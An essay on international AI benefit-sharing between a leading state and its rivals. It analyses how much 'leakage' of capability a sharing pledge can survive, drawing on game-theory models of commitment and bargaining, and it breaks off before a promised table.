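# Sharing the Benefits of Advanced AI Without Sharing the Power to Challenge Its Owner

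## What could be shared, and what the owner of advanced AI would fear

International AI benefit-sharing means giving other countries part of the gains from advanced artificial intelligence, and it can take very different forms. Suppose a company owns an AI model that designs medicines. Its government could send a neighbouring country a supply of a drug the model designed, or a copy of the model itself. The drug would help patients until it ran out, but the recipient could keep using the model to design treatments for other diseases. If the model were general-purpose, the recipient could also use it to write software, break into computer networks or help build a better model. The sender could not get the copy back. A trained model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run it.

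The choice of what to share may come down to cost between friendly countries, but between rivals it is a question of security. Several writers on AI policy expect one state to pull far ahead in AI, and they want that state (the leader, a term that includes the firms it controls) to promise other states (the recipients) a share of what its systems produce. Such a sharing pledge also serves the leader. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), suggests that a dominant United States might share with its competitors, under restrictions, to reassure them that their basic economic and security interests are safe. In a summary of the report, Clare, Manning and Dennis add that sharing can make a race less intense by reducing the harm of losing it.

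The leader fears that what it shares will help a rival challenge it. It would therefore rather share consumption benefits than capability. Consumption benefits are things that make people better off when used, such as medicine, food, income or a service. Capability is the means to build or run advanced AI or other military power. It includes compute (the chips and data centres on which AI trains and runs), model weights, and know-how (the methods and practical skill behind a product).

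### Three offers to lead first and share afterwards

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the boldest of these offers in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, to give its owner an overwhelming military advantage. He thinks a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technology was against Iraq in 1991, and might even let the leader destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival could use them. He therefore wants the United States to offer China and other adversaries a deal only once its victory is clear. The United States would leave their internal affairs alone and share the "peaceful benefits" of superintelligence, and they would accept nonproliferation and common safety norms. He reasons that the losing side would have no better option and the winner would avoid a standoff or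 a last desperate attack. Aschenbrenner does not specify which benefits count as peaceful.

In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, described a plan in which a coalition of democracies would secure its own supply of chips, block or delay its adversaries' supply, and use AI to gain military superiority. Amodei calls this the stick. The carrot is a share in AI's benefits for a growing group of countries that support the coalition, until even the worst adversaries are better off giving up the competition and taking the same bargain. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, quotes this passage in *The Hopium Wars* (2024) and rejects the plan. He argues that it would push both sides to build AI that nobody can control, leaving no winner to share the benefits.

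In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei opposes selling chips, chip-making tools or data centres to the Chinese government. He argues that China is several years behind in producing frontier chips in quantity, and that the critical period for building powerful AI probably falls within those years. He also worries that a lead in AI compounds, because each generation can help design the next. If he is right, even a small early transfer of capability could matter a great deal.

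Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) is closer to a treaty. Member states would regulate their own most advanced AI, those that gain most from it would share the benefits, and all of them would cooperate to keep high-risk systems, and the chips behind them, from states outside the agreement. Sharing could mean subsidised use of AI models, help in adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity to run them, support for domestic expertise, or cash. O'Keefe recognises that a recipient might leave the agreement and keep the compute and the model weights, so the sharing has to be both useful to recipients and "robust to their defection".

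All three proposals take nuclear diplomacy as a model, in particular the American offer of the 1950s to share civilian nuclear technology.

### Why the promise is hard to believe

Economists call a promise time-inconsistent when the party making it has good reason to make it now and will have good reason to break it later. While the AI race is still open, the leader wants its rival to slow its own AI programme, refrain from stealing weights and leave the leader's data centres alone. Once the leader is too far ahead to catch, it already has these things or no longer needs them. It would still have to pay for sharing, and the recipient may have no way to punish a default. Even a sincere promise can be broken, because a later government may prefer to spend the money on something else. A rival that foresees this will refuse the deal and keep racing, even if the deal would have left both sides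 better off. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

In *Sharing the AI Windfall*, Michel Justen reviews the usual ways to make commitments credible, including a record of kept promises, outside inspectors, ratified treaties, exchanges in small reversible steps, and valuables held in escrow. He concedes that these may stop working late in the race, because very advanced AI might make the leader so rich and so safe from attack that it could break nearly any commitment and suffer little for it. Cooperation will fail if other states believe this, even if they are wrong.

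Far smaller promises have a poor record. According to Dennis and colleagues, in 2023 only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the United Nations target of giving 0.7 per cent of national income in foreign aid. They also cite OpenAI, which initially capped its investors' returns and planned to pass any excess to a non-profit. By early 2025 the company was reportedly planning to move away from that model to attract investors.

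Aschenbrenner's timing makes the commitment problem worse because his offer comes when the rival has the least left to trade. O'Keefe's members would keep cooperating on export controls and safety rules, which gives the leader a continuing reason to keep sharing. The more a gift strengthens a possible challenger, the more the leader gains by breaking its promise, and in formal models this limits what the leader can credibly pledge.

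### What a leader could hand over

Dennis and colleagues divide what could be shared into the resources used to build AI, access to the finished systems, and the financial proceeds, and they attach different risks to each. Sharing resources (compute, data, talent, training methods) could help malicious actors build systems for cyberattacks or biological weapons. It could also bring new competitors to the frontier, and developers under competitive pressure may skimp on safety testing. Sharing access invites misuse, and if a model's weights are openly available, nobody can recall it after a danger is discovered.

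The GovAI report by Dennis and colleagues lists legal and practical obstacles specific to sharing proceeds: companies' duties to their shareholders, the choice of intermediary, and who within a country should receive the money. It names no separate security risk, which is reasonable for the low- and middle-income countries it mostly covers. Sharing proceeds with a rival could pose one, because cash is the most flexible of the three things on offer and, as the report notes, can buy AI resources.

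Finished goods are hard to place in this scheme. Justen counts new cures and diagnostic tools as "financial and resource-based" benefits, along with energy, electricity grids and disaster insurance. The table is ordered from finished goods to the means of making AI.

| What the leader gives | Can the leader take it back? | Can the recipient copy it? | Can the recipient turn it to other uses? |
|---|---|---|---|
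| Medicines, food and other finished goods | No, though it can stop later deliveries | Sometimes, by taking the product apart | Seldom, apart from resale |
| Money | No, though it can stop later payments | No | Yes, almost any |
| Hosted AI services, which run on the leader's machines | Yes, at any time | Not the weights, though the answers can help to train another model | Yes for a general model, much less for a narrow one |
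| Rented compute in the leader's data centres | Yes | No | Yes, unless the provider checks what customers run |
| Chips and data centres in the recipient's country | Hardly, unless the hardware has built-in controls | Only with an advanced chip industry | Yes, for running models and perhaps for training them |
| Weights | No | Yes, at almost no cost | Yes, including changes to the model |
| Know-how | No | Yes, by teaching it | Yes, for building further systems |

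The owner can adjust a hosted service in many ways. Justen writes that it could offer a narrow model for healthcare instead of a general one, or a model one to three generations behind its best. It could also filter answers, monitor use in real time or audit it occasionally, and limit the speed or the number of copies that run at once. Shared compute allows some similar controls. Dennis and colleagues suggest that cloud providers could classify their customers' workloads to detect the training of high-risk models, and that future chips might enforce limits themselves, though enforcement by chips still needs a good deal of research.

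Amodei observes that a country with large data centres on its soil can run frontier AI at scale even if it can't advance the frontier, and that its government could seize the data centres. He considers this less dangerous than a state developing frontier AI itself, but the risk of seizure means that a rental contract protects the owner less when the machines are abroad than when they are at home.

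Know-how may be the easiest thing to lose. Aschenbrenner thinks the leading laboratories' algorithmic advantage could soon equal the advantage of a computing cluster ten or even a hundred times larger, and that someone could pass on the essential recipe in a one-hour call. Some people reply that large training runs also depend on practical skill that no document conveys, but Aschenbrenner answers that Chinese engineers already have that skill, so the recipe would be the main thing they lack.

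The recipient reads the table in reverse, because a service that the leader can switch off is safe for the leader but requires the recipient to trust that it will stay on. Justen therefore notes that a promise of revocable benefits needs to be more credible. Dennis and colleagues describe how a country might come to depend on foreign models for its public services and then be threatened with losing access to them unless it changes some policy. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, object to the word "sharing" on similar grounds, because it can be used to describe dependence.

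Much of the literature on benefit-sharing starts from fairness to poorer countries and treats some capability as part of what they are owed. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, an Oxford working paper (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), defines benefit-sharing as the fair distribution of AI's opportunities and gains, and of access to them, under conditions of safety. Its framework rests on redistribution of economic gains, technology transfer with capacity-building, and non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities. A leader in AI could pursue all three with a country it does not fear, but with a rival, technology transfer and non-proliferation quickly conflict.

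### How a gift turns into capability

Even shared medicine can strengthen an army. A shared item may be directly useful for weapons or AI. For example, a vaccine against a dangerous pathogen also protects the soldiers of a state that intends to use that pathogen. An item may also reveal how it was made. A chemist can often work out a drug's structure from a pill and then copy the drug, though the pill reveals nothing about the AI model that designed it. A hosted model reveals more, because the recipient can train its own model on the answers, which AI researchers call distillation.

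The remaining route is through released resources, meaning the money, labour or materials that a gift frees for other purposes. If a government was going to buy the drug anyway, a free supply leaves it with money to spend on missiles. A cure for a disease the state had left untreated releases less, at least at first, although people who recover go back to work and pay taxes.

The leakage rate is the share of a transfer's value that the recipient can turn into capability, directly or indirectly. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the leader gives medicine worth $10 billion, the recipient's health ministry spends $4 billion less as a result, and a quarter of that saving goes into weapons and data centres. The recipient has gained $1 billion in capability, so the leakage rate is 10 per cent. For a gift of chips, the rate could be close to 100 per cent. The rate also depends on the recipient,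 because compute is of limited use to a country without the engineers to exploit it, as Dennis and colleagues stress. A rival with a strong AI industry is therefore most likely to turn a shipment of chips into power.

Some consumption benefits may also reduce a recipient's desire for its own AI capability. The Center for a New American Security (2025), a Washington think tank, advises the US government to support access to useful AI applications abroad, partly so that other countries feel less need for their own frontier compute. This may work with partners whose interest is mainly commercial. It seems less likely to work with a state that wants its own AI for military reasons, because applications such as good medical software would not meet that need.

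Justen calls a transfer power-sharing if it shifts the balance of power between giver and recipient, and benefit-sharing if it leaves that balance roughly unchanged. Monitored access to a model is normally benefit-sharing. He counts sharing the weights of a frontier model, offensive military technology or a veto over major decisions about AI development as power-sharing. He admits that the line is blurry. Financial investment, for example, is a typical benefit, but a very lucrative payment that the leader cannot revoke begins to look like a transfer of power.

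The leader's exposure is the size of the gift multiplied by the leakage rate, the share of the gift that adds to the recipient's capability. At a rate of 5 per cent, $10 billion in aid adds $500 million, which a dominant state could probably ignore, but $2 trillion adds $100 billion. A pledge to a rival might have to be nearer $2 trillion, since Justen doubts that ordinary benefits would be enough to persuade China to stop developing extremely advanced AI.

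## Formal theory: how much leakage a promise to share can survive

A leader deciding whether to honour its pledge must weigh the goods it would give up, and any strength they would add to a possible challenger, against the loss of trust and possible retaliation if it breaks the pledge. Since the late 1980s, political scientists have studied parts of this decision with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. They had trade and territory in mind, so their results need some adapting before they apply to medicines or model weights.

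### When a rival's gain matters

Suppose a deal would make the leader 10 units richer and the recipient 30 units richer. The leader will accept if it cares about absolute gains (how much better off it ends up), but it may refuse if it cares about relative gains (how much it gains compared with the recipient), because the recipient gains 20 units more. Scholars of international relations long treated this as a disagreement about what states want. Liberals assumed that states pursue absolute gains and expected substantial cooperation, while realists assumed that they pursue relative gains and expected little.

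Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, traced the difference to the constraints that states face. Even a state that wants only to be well off has to worry about a rival's gains if the rival could use them to attack it. If war would do so much damage that neither side would start one, the same state can ignore the 20-unit gap. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), a political scientist's blog post, also argues, drawing on Powell's later work, that how much a state cares about relative gains depends on its security environment and so should be explained rather than assumed.

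In a published exchange, *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), the realist Joseph Grieco called Powell's model constructive but objected that it ignores other important reasons for states to be sensitive to relative gains. One such reason appears in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon, 2018), where arms help a state deter attack and take territory but also influence how it settles other disputes. A recipient that could never win a war against the leader might still use new capability to get its way over shipping lanes or trade rules. So the harm from a leak may be small when war is unlikely, but it probably isn't zero.

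The number of states also matters. Snidal argues in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* that relative gains impede cooperation between two states but matter much less among many. An AI race between one leader and one serious rival is close to the two-state case, but a leader sharing with dozens of small countries is far from it.

Optimists about cooperation often appeal to repetition, which requires both sides to survive the first round. The blog post gives the standard example, the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither cheated. In the post's version, each side loses 5 points a round if both cheat and 1 point if both cooperate, so cooperating for three rounds saves each side 12 points. The post points out that the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma if one side can eliminate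 the other, because there may be no second round. Aschenbrenner's leader, with its overwhelming military advantage, would have roughly that ability.

### Trade profits that pay for arms

In *Bipolarity, Multipolarity, and Free Trade*, Gowa (1989) argues that the prisoner's dilemma misses the most critical aspect of free trade, its security externalities. An externality is an effect of a deal that the people making it do not have to count. Trade lets a country get the same goods with less labour and material, and its government can put the savings into the armed forces. The foreign merchants who trade with it make a profit, but their own country then faces a stronger army. If the two countries are allies, this effect is welcome.

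This is the released-resources route, and it gives the leader a strong reason to care who the recipient is. Gowa expected free trade to come more easily in a world with two great powers than in one with several, partly because an ally's threat to leave is less credible when there are only two camps, so the wealth it gains stays on the same side. For this reason, a coalition of democracies like the one Amodei describes could tolerate a high leakage rate among its own members, as long as they stayed in. A transfer to the rival outside the coalition would strengthen the other side instead.

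Gowa's argument does not establish how large the effect is. A recipient that spends 2 per cent of its gain on weapons poses a different problem from one that spends half, and a leader can tell which it faces only from evidence on budgets and trade.

### Giving away something that changes the next bargain

Other transfers strengthen the recipient directly. *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1996) analyses this case using territory. Two states repeatedly divide a stretch of land. In each round one state (the demander) proposes a division, and the other (the giver) accepts it or goes to war. A war eliminates one of them. The demander's chance of winning rises with the amount of land it held in the previous round, so each concession improves its odds in the next.

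Fearon proved that the giver will make some concessions, even though each one invites another demand, provided that a small piece of land changes the odds of winning a war only slightly. The demander can then always find a demand small enough that the giver would rather yield than fight, and it does better by making that demand than by asking for more and having to fight. So no war occurs. In many cases the giver loses its land one thin slice at a time, which strategists call salami tactics.

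Fearon then compared this with bargaining over an object that has no effect on power, a case that applies directly to consumption benefits. Let W be the giver's cost of war and δ the discount factor, the weight a state puts on the next round relative to this one. If the object does not affect power, the demander gets W(1−δ) beyond its starting share, all at once, and asks for nothing further. If the chance of winning equals the share of land held, each slice is only W(1−δ)².

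Suppose the giver's losses from a war would equal what the whole territory yields in one round (W = 1), and δ is 0.9. The giver will immediately give up 10 per cent of a harmless object, but only 1 per cent per round of an object that brings power, so the second concession takes ten rounds to match the first. In general it takes 1/(1−δ) rounds, so with a δ of 0.99 it would take a hundred. A state that cares more about the future (a higher δ) will give up less power in any one round.

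The comparison with Fearon's model holds even though a leader that honours a pledge is keeping a promise rather than yielding out of fear of war. In both cases, the giver faces the same pressure and gives up far more when what it gives confers no power.

The result of repeated small concessions depends on how steeply a state's odds of winning a war rise with its resources. If extra resources bring diminishing military returns, the concessions usually lead to a stable and roughly equal division. If they bring increasing returns, the state that starts ahead ends up with nearly everything. AI would belong to the second group if Amodei is right to worry that a lead in AI compounds. The weaker state would then make concessions to the stronger one, whereas a sharing pledge requires the stronger state to concede to the weaker.

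All of this assumes that power changes smoothly. Fearon's counterexample is a river between two states. As long as each holds its own bank, both can defend themselves. If one gives up a strip of its bank, it loses the protection of the river, and its chance of winning a war drops suddenly. The other state might prefer to take the strip and stop there, because that would avoid a war, but both know that once it holds the strip it will use its new strength to demand more. If the first state cares enough about the future, and the other would rather fight than live with the present border, they fight over a strip that may be worth very little in itself. Fearon mentions the Golan Heights as territory of this kind.

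The same thing happens if the object can only be handed over in indivisible units. However small the smallest unit is, a sufficiently patient giver will refuse to hand it over. The other side then goes to war if it would rather fight than go without, and otherwise gets nothing. Access to a hosted model is easy to divide, because the owner can add a few more queries or a slightly better version each year. Weights are indivisible, since a recipient either has a working copy or does not. By this reasoning, a leader that had promised weights to a state too weak to fight for them would keep them.

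### How large a shift breaks a bargain

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that one condition explains Fearon's river example and two other causes of war: attacks on a rival that is growing stronger, and attacks that exploit the advantage of striking first. In each case, bargaining fails when power shifts within one period by more than the bargaining surplus. The surplus is the value of everything there is to divide, minus the total that the sides could secure by force. It exists because war destroys some of that value.

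In symbols, with state 1 as the side that is gaining strength, bargaining breaks down if

δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

Here B is the total value of present and future benefits, and M₁(t) and M₂(t) are what states 1 and 2 could each secure by force at time t. The left side measures how fast state 1 is gaining power, and the right side is the surplus.

When states are very patient, the declining state prefers to fight now if its rival's chance of winning is about to rise by more than s/(1−s), where s is the share of the stakes that war destroys. Peace can therefore survive a shift of up to 25 percentage points when war destroys 20 per cent of the stakes, but only a little over 5 points when it destroys 5 per cent. This agrees with Powell's 1991 article, where a rival's gains are also dangerous when war destroys little.

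Powell also corrected one of Fearon's results, and the correction implies that a modest jump in the recipient's power need not wreck a deal. In Fearon's 1996 model, any sudden jump in power, even a small one from gaining a river or mountain pass, can cause a war if the states are patient enough. This is because the model treats war as a one-time loss, which becomes negligible next to an endless future. Powell thinks it more natural to assume that war destroys a lasting share, s, of the benefits. The jump then has to be at least s/(1−s) to guarantee a war.

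However, a leader that regrets its pledge can stop sending the goods, which harms it much less than war would. Leakage far too small to cause a war in Powell's model could therefore still end a sharing arrangement. The losses a leader would suffer from breaking its pledge protect the arrangement, and for a dominant state these may be a good deal smaller than the losses from fighting.

The same reasoning limits promises that involve no leakage. Once the leader is strong, it will not accept less of its output than it could secure by force, so during the race it can credibly promise only the remainder. If it had a 95 per cent chance of winning a war that would destroy a tenth of the output, force would secure it 85.5 per cent on average, leaving at most 14.5 per cent to promise. With a 99 per cent chance of winning and only 1 per cent destroyed, about 2 per cent is left. These figures are invented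 and assume that force alone holds the leader to its word. The leader could credibly promise more if it cared about its reputation or if the recipient had some way to punish it.

### When the leader can arm in reply

In the arguments so far, the leader does nothing as the recipient grows stronger. Morrow (1997), in *When Do "Relative Gains" Impede Trade?*, objects that states can respond to a threat by arming. In the deal that brings the leader 10 units and the recipient 30, if the recipient spends a tenth of its gain on weapons, the leader can match this with 3 units and keep 7. If the recipient spends a fifth, the leader keeps 4. The leader would be better off refusing the deal only if the recipient spends more than a third. Morrow concludes that relative gains should not block trade even between rivals, unless states put a large fraction of the gain into arms or one side gets nearly all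 of it.

In *Arming in the global economy*, Garfinkel, Syropoulos and Yotov (2020) model countries that choose how much to arm. They find that trade between two adversaries reduces each one's incentive to arm, holding the other's arms fixed. If the two have a similar mix of resources, both divert less to conflict. Otherwise one may arm more, but the total still falls. The effect works through the terms of trade, the prices a country gets for its exports relative to what it pays for imports. A gift has no such prices, so the result supports trade with a rival more than it supports a one-sided transfer.

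Morrow's reply has a similar difficulty with sharing pledges. In a trade, the leader can pay for extra weapons out of its own gain, but in a gift the recipient gets the whole gain, the most unequal division possible. The leader did benefit earlier from the rival's restraint during the race, but it keeps that benefit whether or not it shares. It would have to fund the extra weapons from its general wealth, which would at least be large in the scenarios of Aschenbrenner and Amodei.

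Matching also has to take less than the leader gains from the deal. The arithmetic above assumes that one unit of defence cancels one unit of attack. If it took 20 units, the leader would need 60 to cancel the recipient's 3 units of weapons, six times what the leader gained from the deal. Biological weapons might be like this, because a defender has to protect a whole population against an attacker who needs only one pathogen.

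Speed also limits Morrow's reply. A government can see a rival building tanks and warships and build its own in time. But if Aschenbrenner is right that a one-hour call could convey the essential recipe for a frontier model, the leader may learn of the loss only when the rival's model appears. Defence is also a continuing expense, even when it is affordable. Powell shows that a state may prefer fighting if the long-run expense of deterring an attack exceeds the expected cost of removing the threat, though a leader in that position would more likely start by cutting off the gift than by fighting. Morrow's reply therefore works well for goods that leak little and slowly, but poorly for weights or know-how.

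### An illustration: the largest pledge a leader would keep

A simple formula can put these considerations together. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and none of the political scientists above proposed it. It uses five quantities:

- b is the size of the pledge.
- c is the cost the leader feels for each unit it gives. A rich state feels the loss of a unit less than a poor one.
- L is the leakage rate.
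- D is the leader's security loss for each unit of capability that the recipient gains.
- K is the cost to the leader of breaking its word.

Giving b units costs the leader cb directly. The recipient turns Lb of the gift into capability, and this costs the leader a further LbD in security. The leader keeps its word if the two together are no greater than the cost of breaking it:

cb + LbD ≤ K

Dividing both sides by c + LD gives the largest pledge the leader would keep, K/(c + LD). A recipient that knows these numbers will not believe a larger one.

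Let K be 10 and D be 5. The middle column below is for a leader that feels a cost of 0.1 per unit given. The last column is for the same leader after AI has made it so rich that it feels a cost of only 0.01 per unit.

| Leakage rate | Largest credible pledge, c = 0.1 | Largest credible pledge, c = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.02 | 50 | 91 |
| 0.2 | 9.1 | 9.9 |

A leakage rate of 2 per cent halves the pledge even before the leader becomes rich, and a rate of 20 per cent removes nine-tenths of it. More surprisingly, the new wealth helps little when there is leakage. It multiplies the pledge by ten if nothing leaks, but does not quite double it at a leakage rate of 2 per cent and adds less than a tenth at 20 per cent. For the hypothetical shipment of medicine, which has a leakage rate of 10 per cent, the limit on the pledge rises only from 16.7 to 19.6.

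This is because wealth reduces c but not LD. Even if giving cost the leader nothing, the pledge could not exceed K/(LD), which is 100 at a leakage rate of 2 per cent and 10 at 20 per cent. With these numbers, great abundance from AI would make generosity easy only for transfers that leak almost nothing. People who expect such abundance sometimes assume that generosity will come easily in general, since the leader could give away a fortune without noticing.

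Small leaks also matter more for a richer leader. Leakage halves the pledge when L equals c/D, which is 2 per cent for the poorer leader and 0.2 per cent for the richer one. The richer leader therefore has more reason to reduce leakage, for example by giving medicines that the recipient's government would not otherwise have bought. Cutting leakage from 20 to 10 per cent nearly doubles what the richer leader can credibly promise, which is about the same effect as doubling the cost of breaking its word.

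### What happens as the lead grows

The illustration holds D and K fixed as the leader becomes richer, but in practice both would probably change. If the recipient falls far behind, one more unit of capability may hardly threaten the leader. Morrow's argument also suggests that a richer leader would mind leakage less. The leader should not mind a unit of leaked capability more than the cost of the defence that would cancel it, and a richer leader minds that cost less. If D falls tenfold along with c, from 5 to 0.5, the largest credible pledges become 1,000, 500 and 91, and abundance helps at every leakage rate.

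But the leader may also lose less by breaking a promise, as Justen warns. If this loss, K, also falls tenfold, from 10 to 1, the pledges return to 100, 50 and 9.1, their values before the leader became rich. If K falls a hundredfold, the pledges fall to 10, 5 and 0.9, about a tenth of those values, even though the leader is richer and safer than before.

Whether a growing lead makes the leader more trustworthy thus depends on which of the three quantities falls fastest, and no theory settles that. Cost per unit seems almost certain to fall if AI brings the growth its developers expect. The security loss is less certain to fall, because a leader far ahead in AI could still be vulnerable to a pathogen or an attack on its power grid. K depends largely on whether the leader still needs anything from others, as it would under O'Keefe's arrangement. Under Aschenbrenner's, a leader with overwhelming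 superiority could perhaps enforce nonproliferation and safety norms without giving others anything in return.

The recipient has to judge all this during the race, while it still has something to trade, without knowing what K will be in ten years. Suppose c is 0.1, D is 5, and the recipient thinks K is equally likely to be 10 or 1. It can rely only on what it would get if K is 1, which is 10 units of a benefit that does not leak and only 0.9 units of one that leaks at 20 per cent. Anything above that depends on the leader's future circumstances.

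### Thresholds

The formula also assumes that every leaked unit does the same harm, which is not true of some capabilities. Half the chips needed to train a dangerous model may have little military use, while the last few could change the balance of power, much as the strip along the river does in Fearon's model.

Suppose leaked capability does no harm until the recipient has gained 4 units, and that the leader loses 50 if the recipient gains more. Since the leader loses only 10 by breaking its word, it will default on any pledge that would take the recipient past that threshold. The largest credible pledge is then K/c or 4/L, whichever is smaller. For the poorer leader, this is 100 at leakage rates of zero and 2 per cent, and 20 at 20 per cent. For the richer leader, it is 1,000, 200 and 20 at the same three rates. Below the threshold, the leader can credibly pledge more than the straight-line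 formula implies, but at a leakage rate of 20 per cent the richer leader can pledge no more than the poorer one.

This limit applies to the total capability the recipient has gained, which makes a lasting pledge difficult to keep. If 20 per cent of a yearly gift of 5 units leaks into capability, the recipient gains one unit of capability a year and reaches the limit after four years. A recipient that foresees this will value the pledge at four years of gifts, or 20 units, even if it is described as permanent. The limit is less strict if capability wears out, as chips and weapons do. It is stricter if the recipient's own AI programme is advancing, because the gap then closes even without gifts, and an offer that was safe when signed may be unsafe a few years later.

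The leader may also not know where the threshold lies. If it plans to give 50 units and loses 0.1 on each, it uses up 5 of the 10 it is willing to lose. That leaves 5, so if crossing the threshold would mean losing another 50, it will go ahead only if it puts the chance of crossing at 10 per cent or less. A cautious government could therefore refuse a harmless transfer because it cannot rule out crossing the threshold.

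Smooth shifts in power do not cause war in Fearon's model, so sharing in small instalments helps when capability grows smoothly, as it may with extra hours of rented compute. Instalments don't help with model weights, because capability jumps when the last part of the file completes the model. Medicines usually cause no such jump, though a vaccine could if it protected enough soldiers for their government to risk using the pathogen as a weapon.

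The leakage rate need not stay constant either, and for consumption benefits it can fall as the gift grows, which helps the leader. In the earlier example, a $10 billion gift of medicine saved the recipient's health ministry $4 billion and so leaked $1 billion. If the ministry had planned to spend only $4 billion on those medicines, a $20 billion gift would save it no more. Recovered patients would add some leakage, but the direct leak would stay at $1 billion, and the direct leakage rate would fall from 10 to 5 per cent. Leakage from cash has no such ceiling, because the recipient's government can spend the last billion on chips as easily as the first.

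## Formal theory: why a recipient of goods alone cannot enforce the promise

Part of K, the cost of breaking a pledge, comes from what the recipient can do to a leader that defaults, so K depends on what the leader gives. A gift that the recipient can't turn against the leader gives the recipient no added leverage to demand the next delivery. The formula in the previous section leaves out this dependence, so it implies that the safest gift is also the easiest to promise.

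Suppose the leader offers thirty years of free cancer drugs to a rival that closes its frontier AI programme. If deliveries stopped in the first year, the rival could reopen its laboratories and restart the race. After ten years, however, the rival's chips are obsolete, its engineers have found other work, and the leader's models are several generations ahead, so the rival could do little harm if deliveries stopped. It might even be worse off than if it had never accepted the drugs, because its own drug makers have shrunk in the meantime. Giving only harmless goods would therefore remove both the leader's fear of the recipient and the recipient's leverage (its ability to punish the leader for defaulting).

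### A race in which the leader can share knowledge

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) makes this argument precise with a mathematical model. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency because the modeled bargain resembles the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states renounce nuclear weapons and gain access to civilian nuclear technology.

In the model, two states compete to reach transformative AI, a breakthrough that ends the race. Each state's knowledge is counted in discoveries, and the leader starts with more of them. In every period, each state decides whether to pay for research, which may bring a discovery and may also cause an accident that harms both states. Nobody knows how many discoveries the breakthrough requires, but each new discovery at the frontier has the same chance of being the breakthrough. The winner then receives a benefit in every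 later period, and the loser is harmed.

Each discovery also yields value every period. The leader gets all of it if only the leader has the discovery, and each state gets half if both have it. At the end of a period, the leader can share any number of its extra discoveries, but from then on it gets only half their value.

Without a bargain, the states race until one wins or one falls so far behind that it gives up. Under a bargain, the laggard does no research, and the leader hands over one older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader fails to share or the laggard starts research, the bargain ends for good and the race begins.

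Both states can gain from this. The leader is sure to reach the breakthrough first, the laggard gains knowledge without paying for research, and accidents become rarer because only one state is experimenting. Stafford and Trager also show that the bargain can hold even when monitoring is poor. A laggard that researches in secret has to pay for the research and risks an accident that would expose it, so in some cases cheating isn't worth it. If the laggard can't see what the leader has discovered, the leader can instead hand over one discovery on each of a series of fixed dates.

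### Why payments can collapse

In another version of the model, the leader pays the laggard to stay out of the race and keeps its discoveries to itself, so the gap grows with every discovery. A shipment of medicine would have the same effect as money here, because it adds nothing to the laggard's knowledge of AI. Access to a hosted model would too, unless the laggard can learn how to build one from its answers.

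Ongoing payments cannot sustain a deal because both sides can foresee when they will end. Suppose the laggard would stop racing even without payment once it was five discoveries behind. A leader that is five ahead then has no reason to pay. At a gap of four, the laggard can see that the leader's next discovery will end the payments, so it resumes racing while it still has a chance. The leader expects this and stops paying at four, which gives the laggard a reason to resume at three. The same reasoning applies at each smaller gap, back to the day of signing, so the two never reach a deal. One large payment in advance also fails, because the laggard can take the money and keep racing.

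Shared knowledge prevents the collapse because it keeps the laggard as close to the leader as it was at the start. The laggard's threat to resume racing remains effective, so the leader still has a reason to keep its promise.

However, Stafford and Trager also found cases in which payments work as well as knowledge, and others in which only payments work. If discoveries are rare, even a leader that will stop paying after its next discovery may pay for so long that the laggard would rather collect the money than race. Only knowledge works when discoveries come quickly but the breakthrough is still far off. AI research moves quickly, but if the breakthrough is near, as Aschenbrenner and Amodei expect, the model gives less reason to prefer knowledge to money.

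The model also ends at the breakthrough, so neither state makes any decision after it, and the leader keeps its last discovery to itself. A pledge like Aschenbrenner's takes effect at about that point, when the laggard still has the knowledge it received but has no further way to make the winner share.

### A gap neither too small nor too large

A large lead can prevent a race when discoveries bring little immediate benefit, because a distant laggard gives up. If discoveries are immediately valuable, the laggard may keep researching however far behind it is. In that case the leader may share only when the laggard is close enough to be a threat, while the laggard accepts only when it is far enough behind to doubt that it would win. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect.

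In the main example, research costs 1 unit a period and has a 40 per cent chance of producing a discovery, which is worth 0.9 units a period. Each discovery has a 10 per cent chance of being the breakthrough. After the breakthrough, the winner gains 1 unit a period and the loser loses 4. The two sides reach a bargain only when the gap between them is two discoveries. At a gap of one, the laggard prefers to race. At a gap of three or more, the leader refuses to share because it would probably win a race anyway.

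If the harm to the loser falls from 4 to 1, the two sides never reach a bargain, whatever the gap between them. The laggard would now accept at any gap, but the leader has so little to fear from a race that it never shares. Higher stakes can therefore make cooperation easier, because they give the leader more reason to share.

A leader as far ahead as Aschenbrenner imagines would probably no longer gain from sharing knowledge, unless accidents are harmful enough. In that case, the leader keeps sharing even with a laggard that has almost no chance of winning, to stop it from running dangerous experiments, and this gives the laggard leverage.

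### When leakage makes a pledge larger

The earlier formula can include this kind of leverage. What follows is again an illustration with invented numbers, and Stafford and Trager do not propose it. Let

K = k + mL

where k is the cost of reneging from all other sources, such as lost reputation or trade, and m is the leverage that leaked capability gives the recipient. As before, b is the size of the pledge, c the direct cost of each unit given, L the leakage rate, and D the leader's security loss per unit of leaked capability. The leader keeps its word if

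cb + LbD ≤ k + mL

so the largest credible pledge is (k + mL)/(c + LD). Leakage now increases both what the leader would lose by defaulting and what it loses by giving. The slope of the expression with respect to L has the same sign as m(c + LD) − D(k + mL), which simplifies to mc − kD. Leakage therefore raises the largest credible pledge exactly when mc exceeds kD.

The table uses m = 20 and D = 5 throughout.

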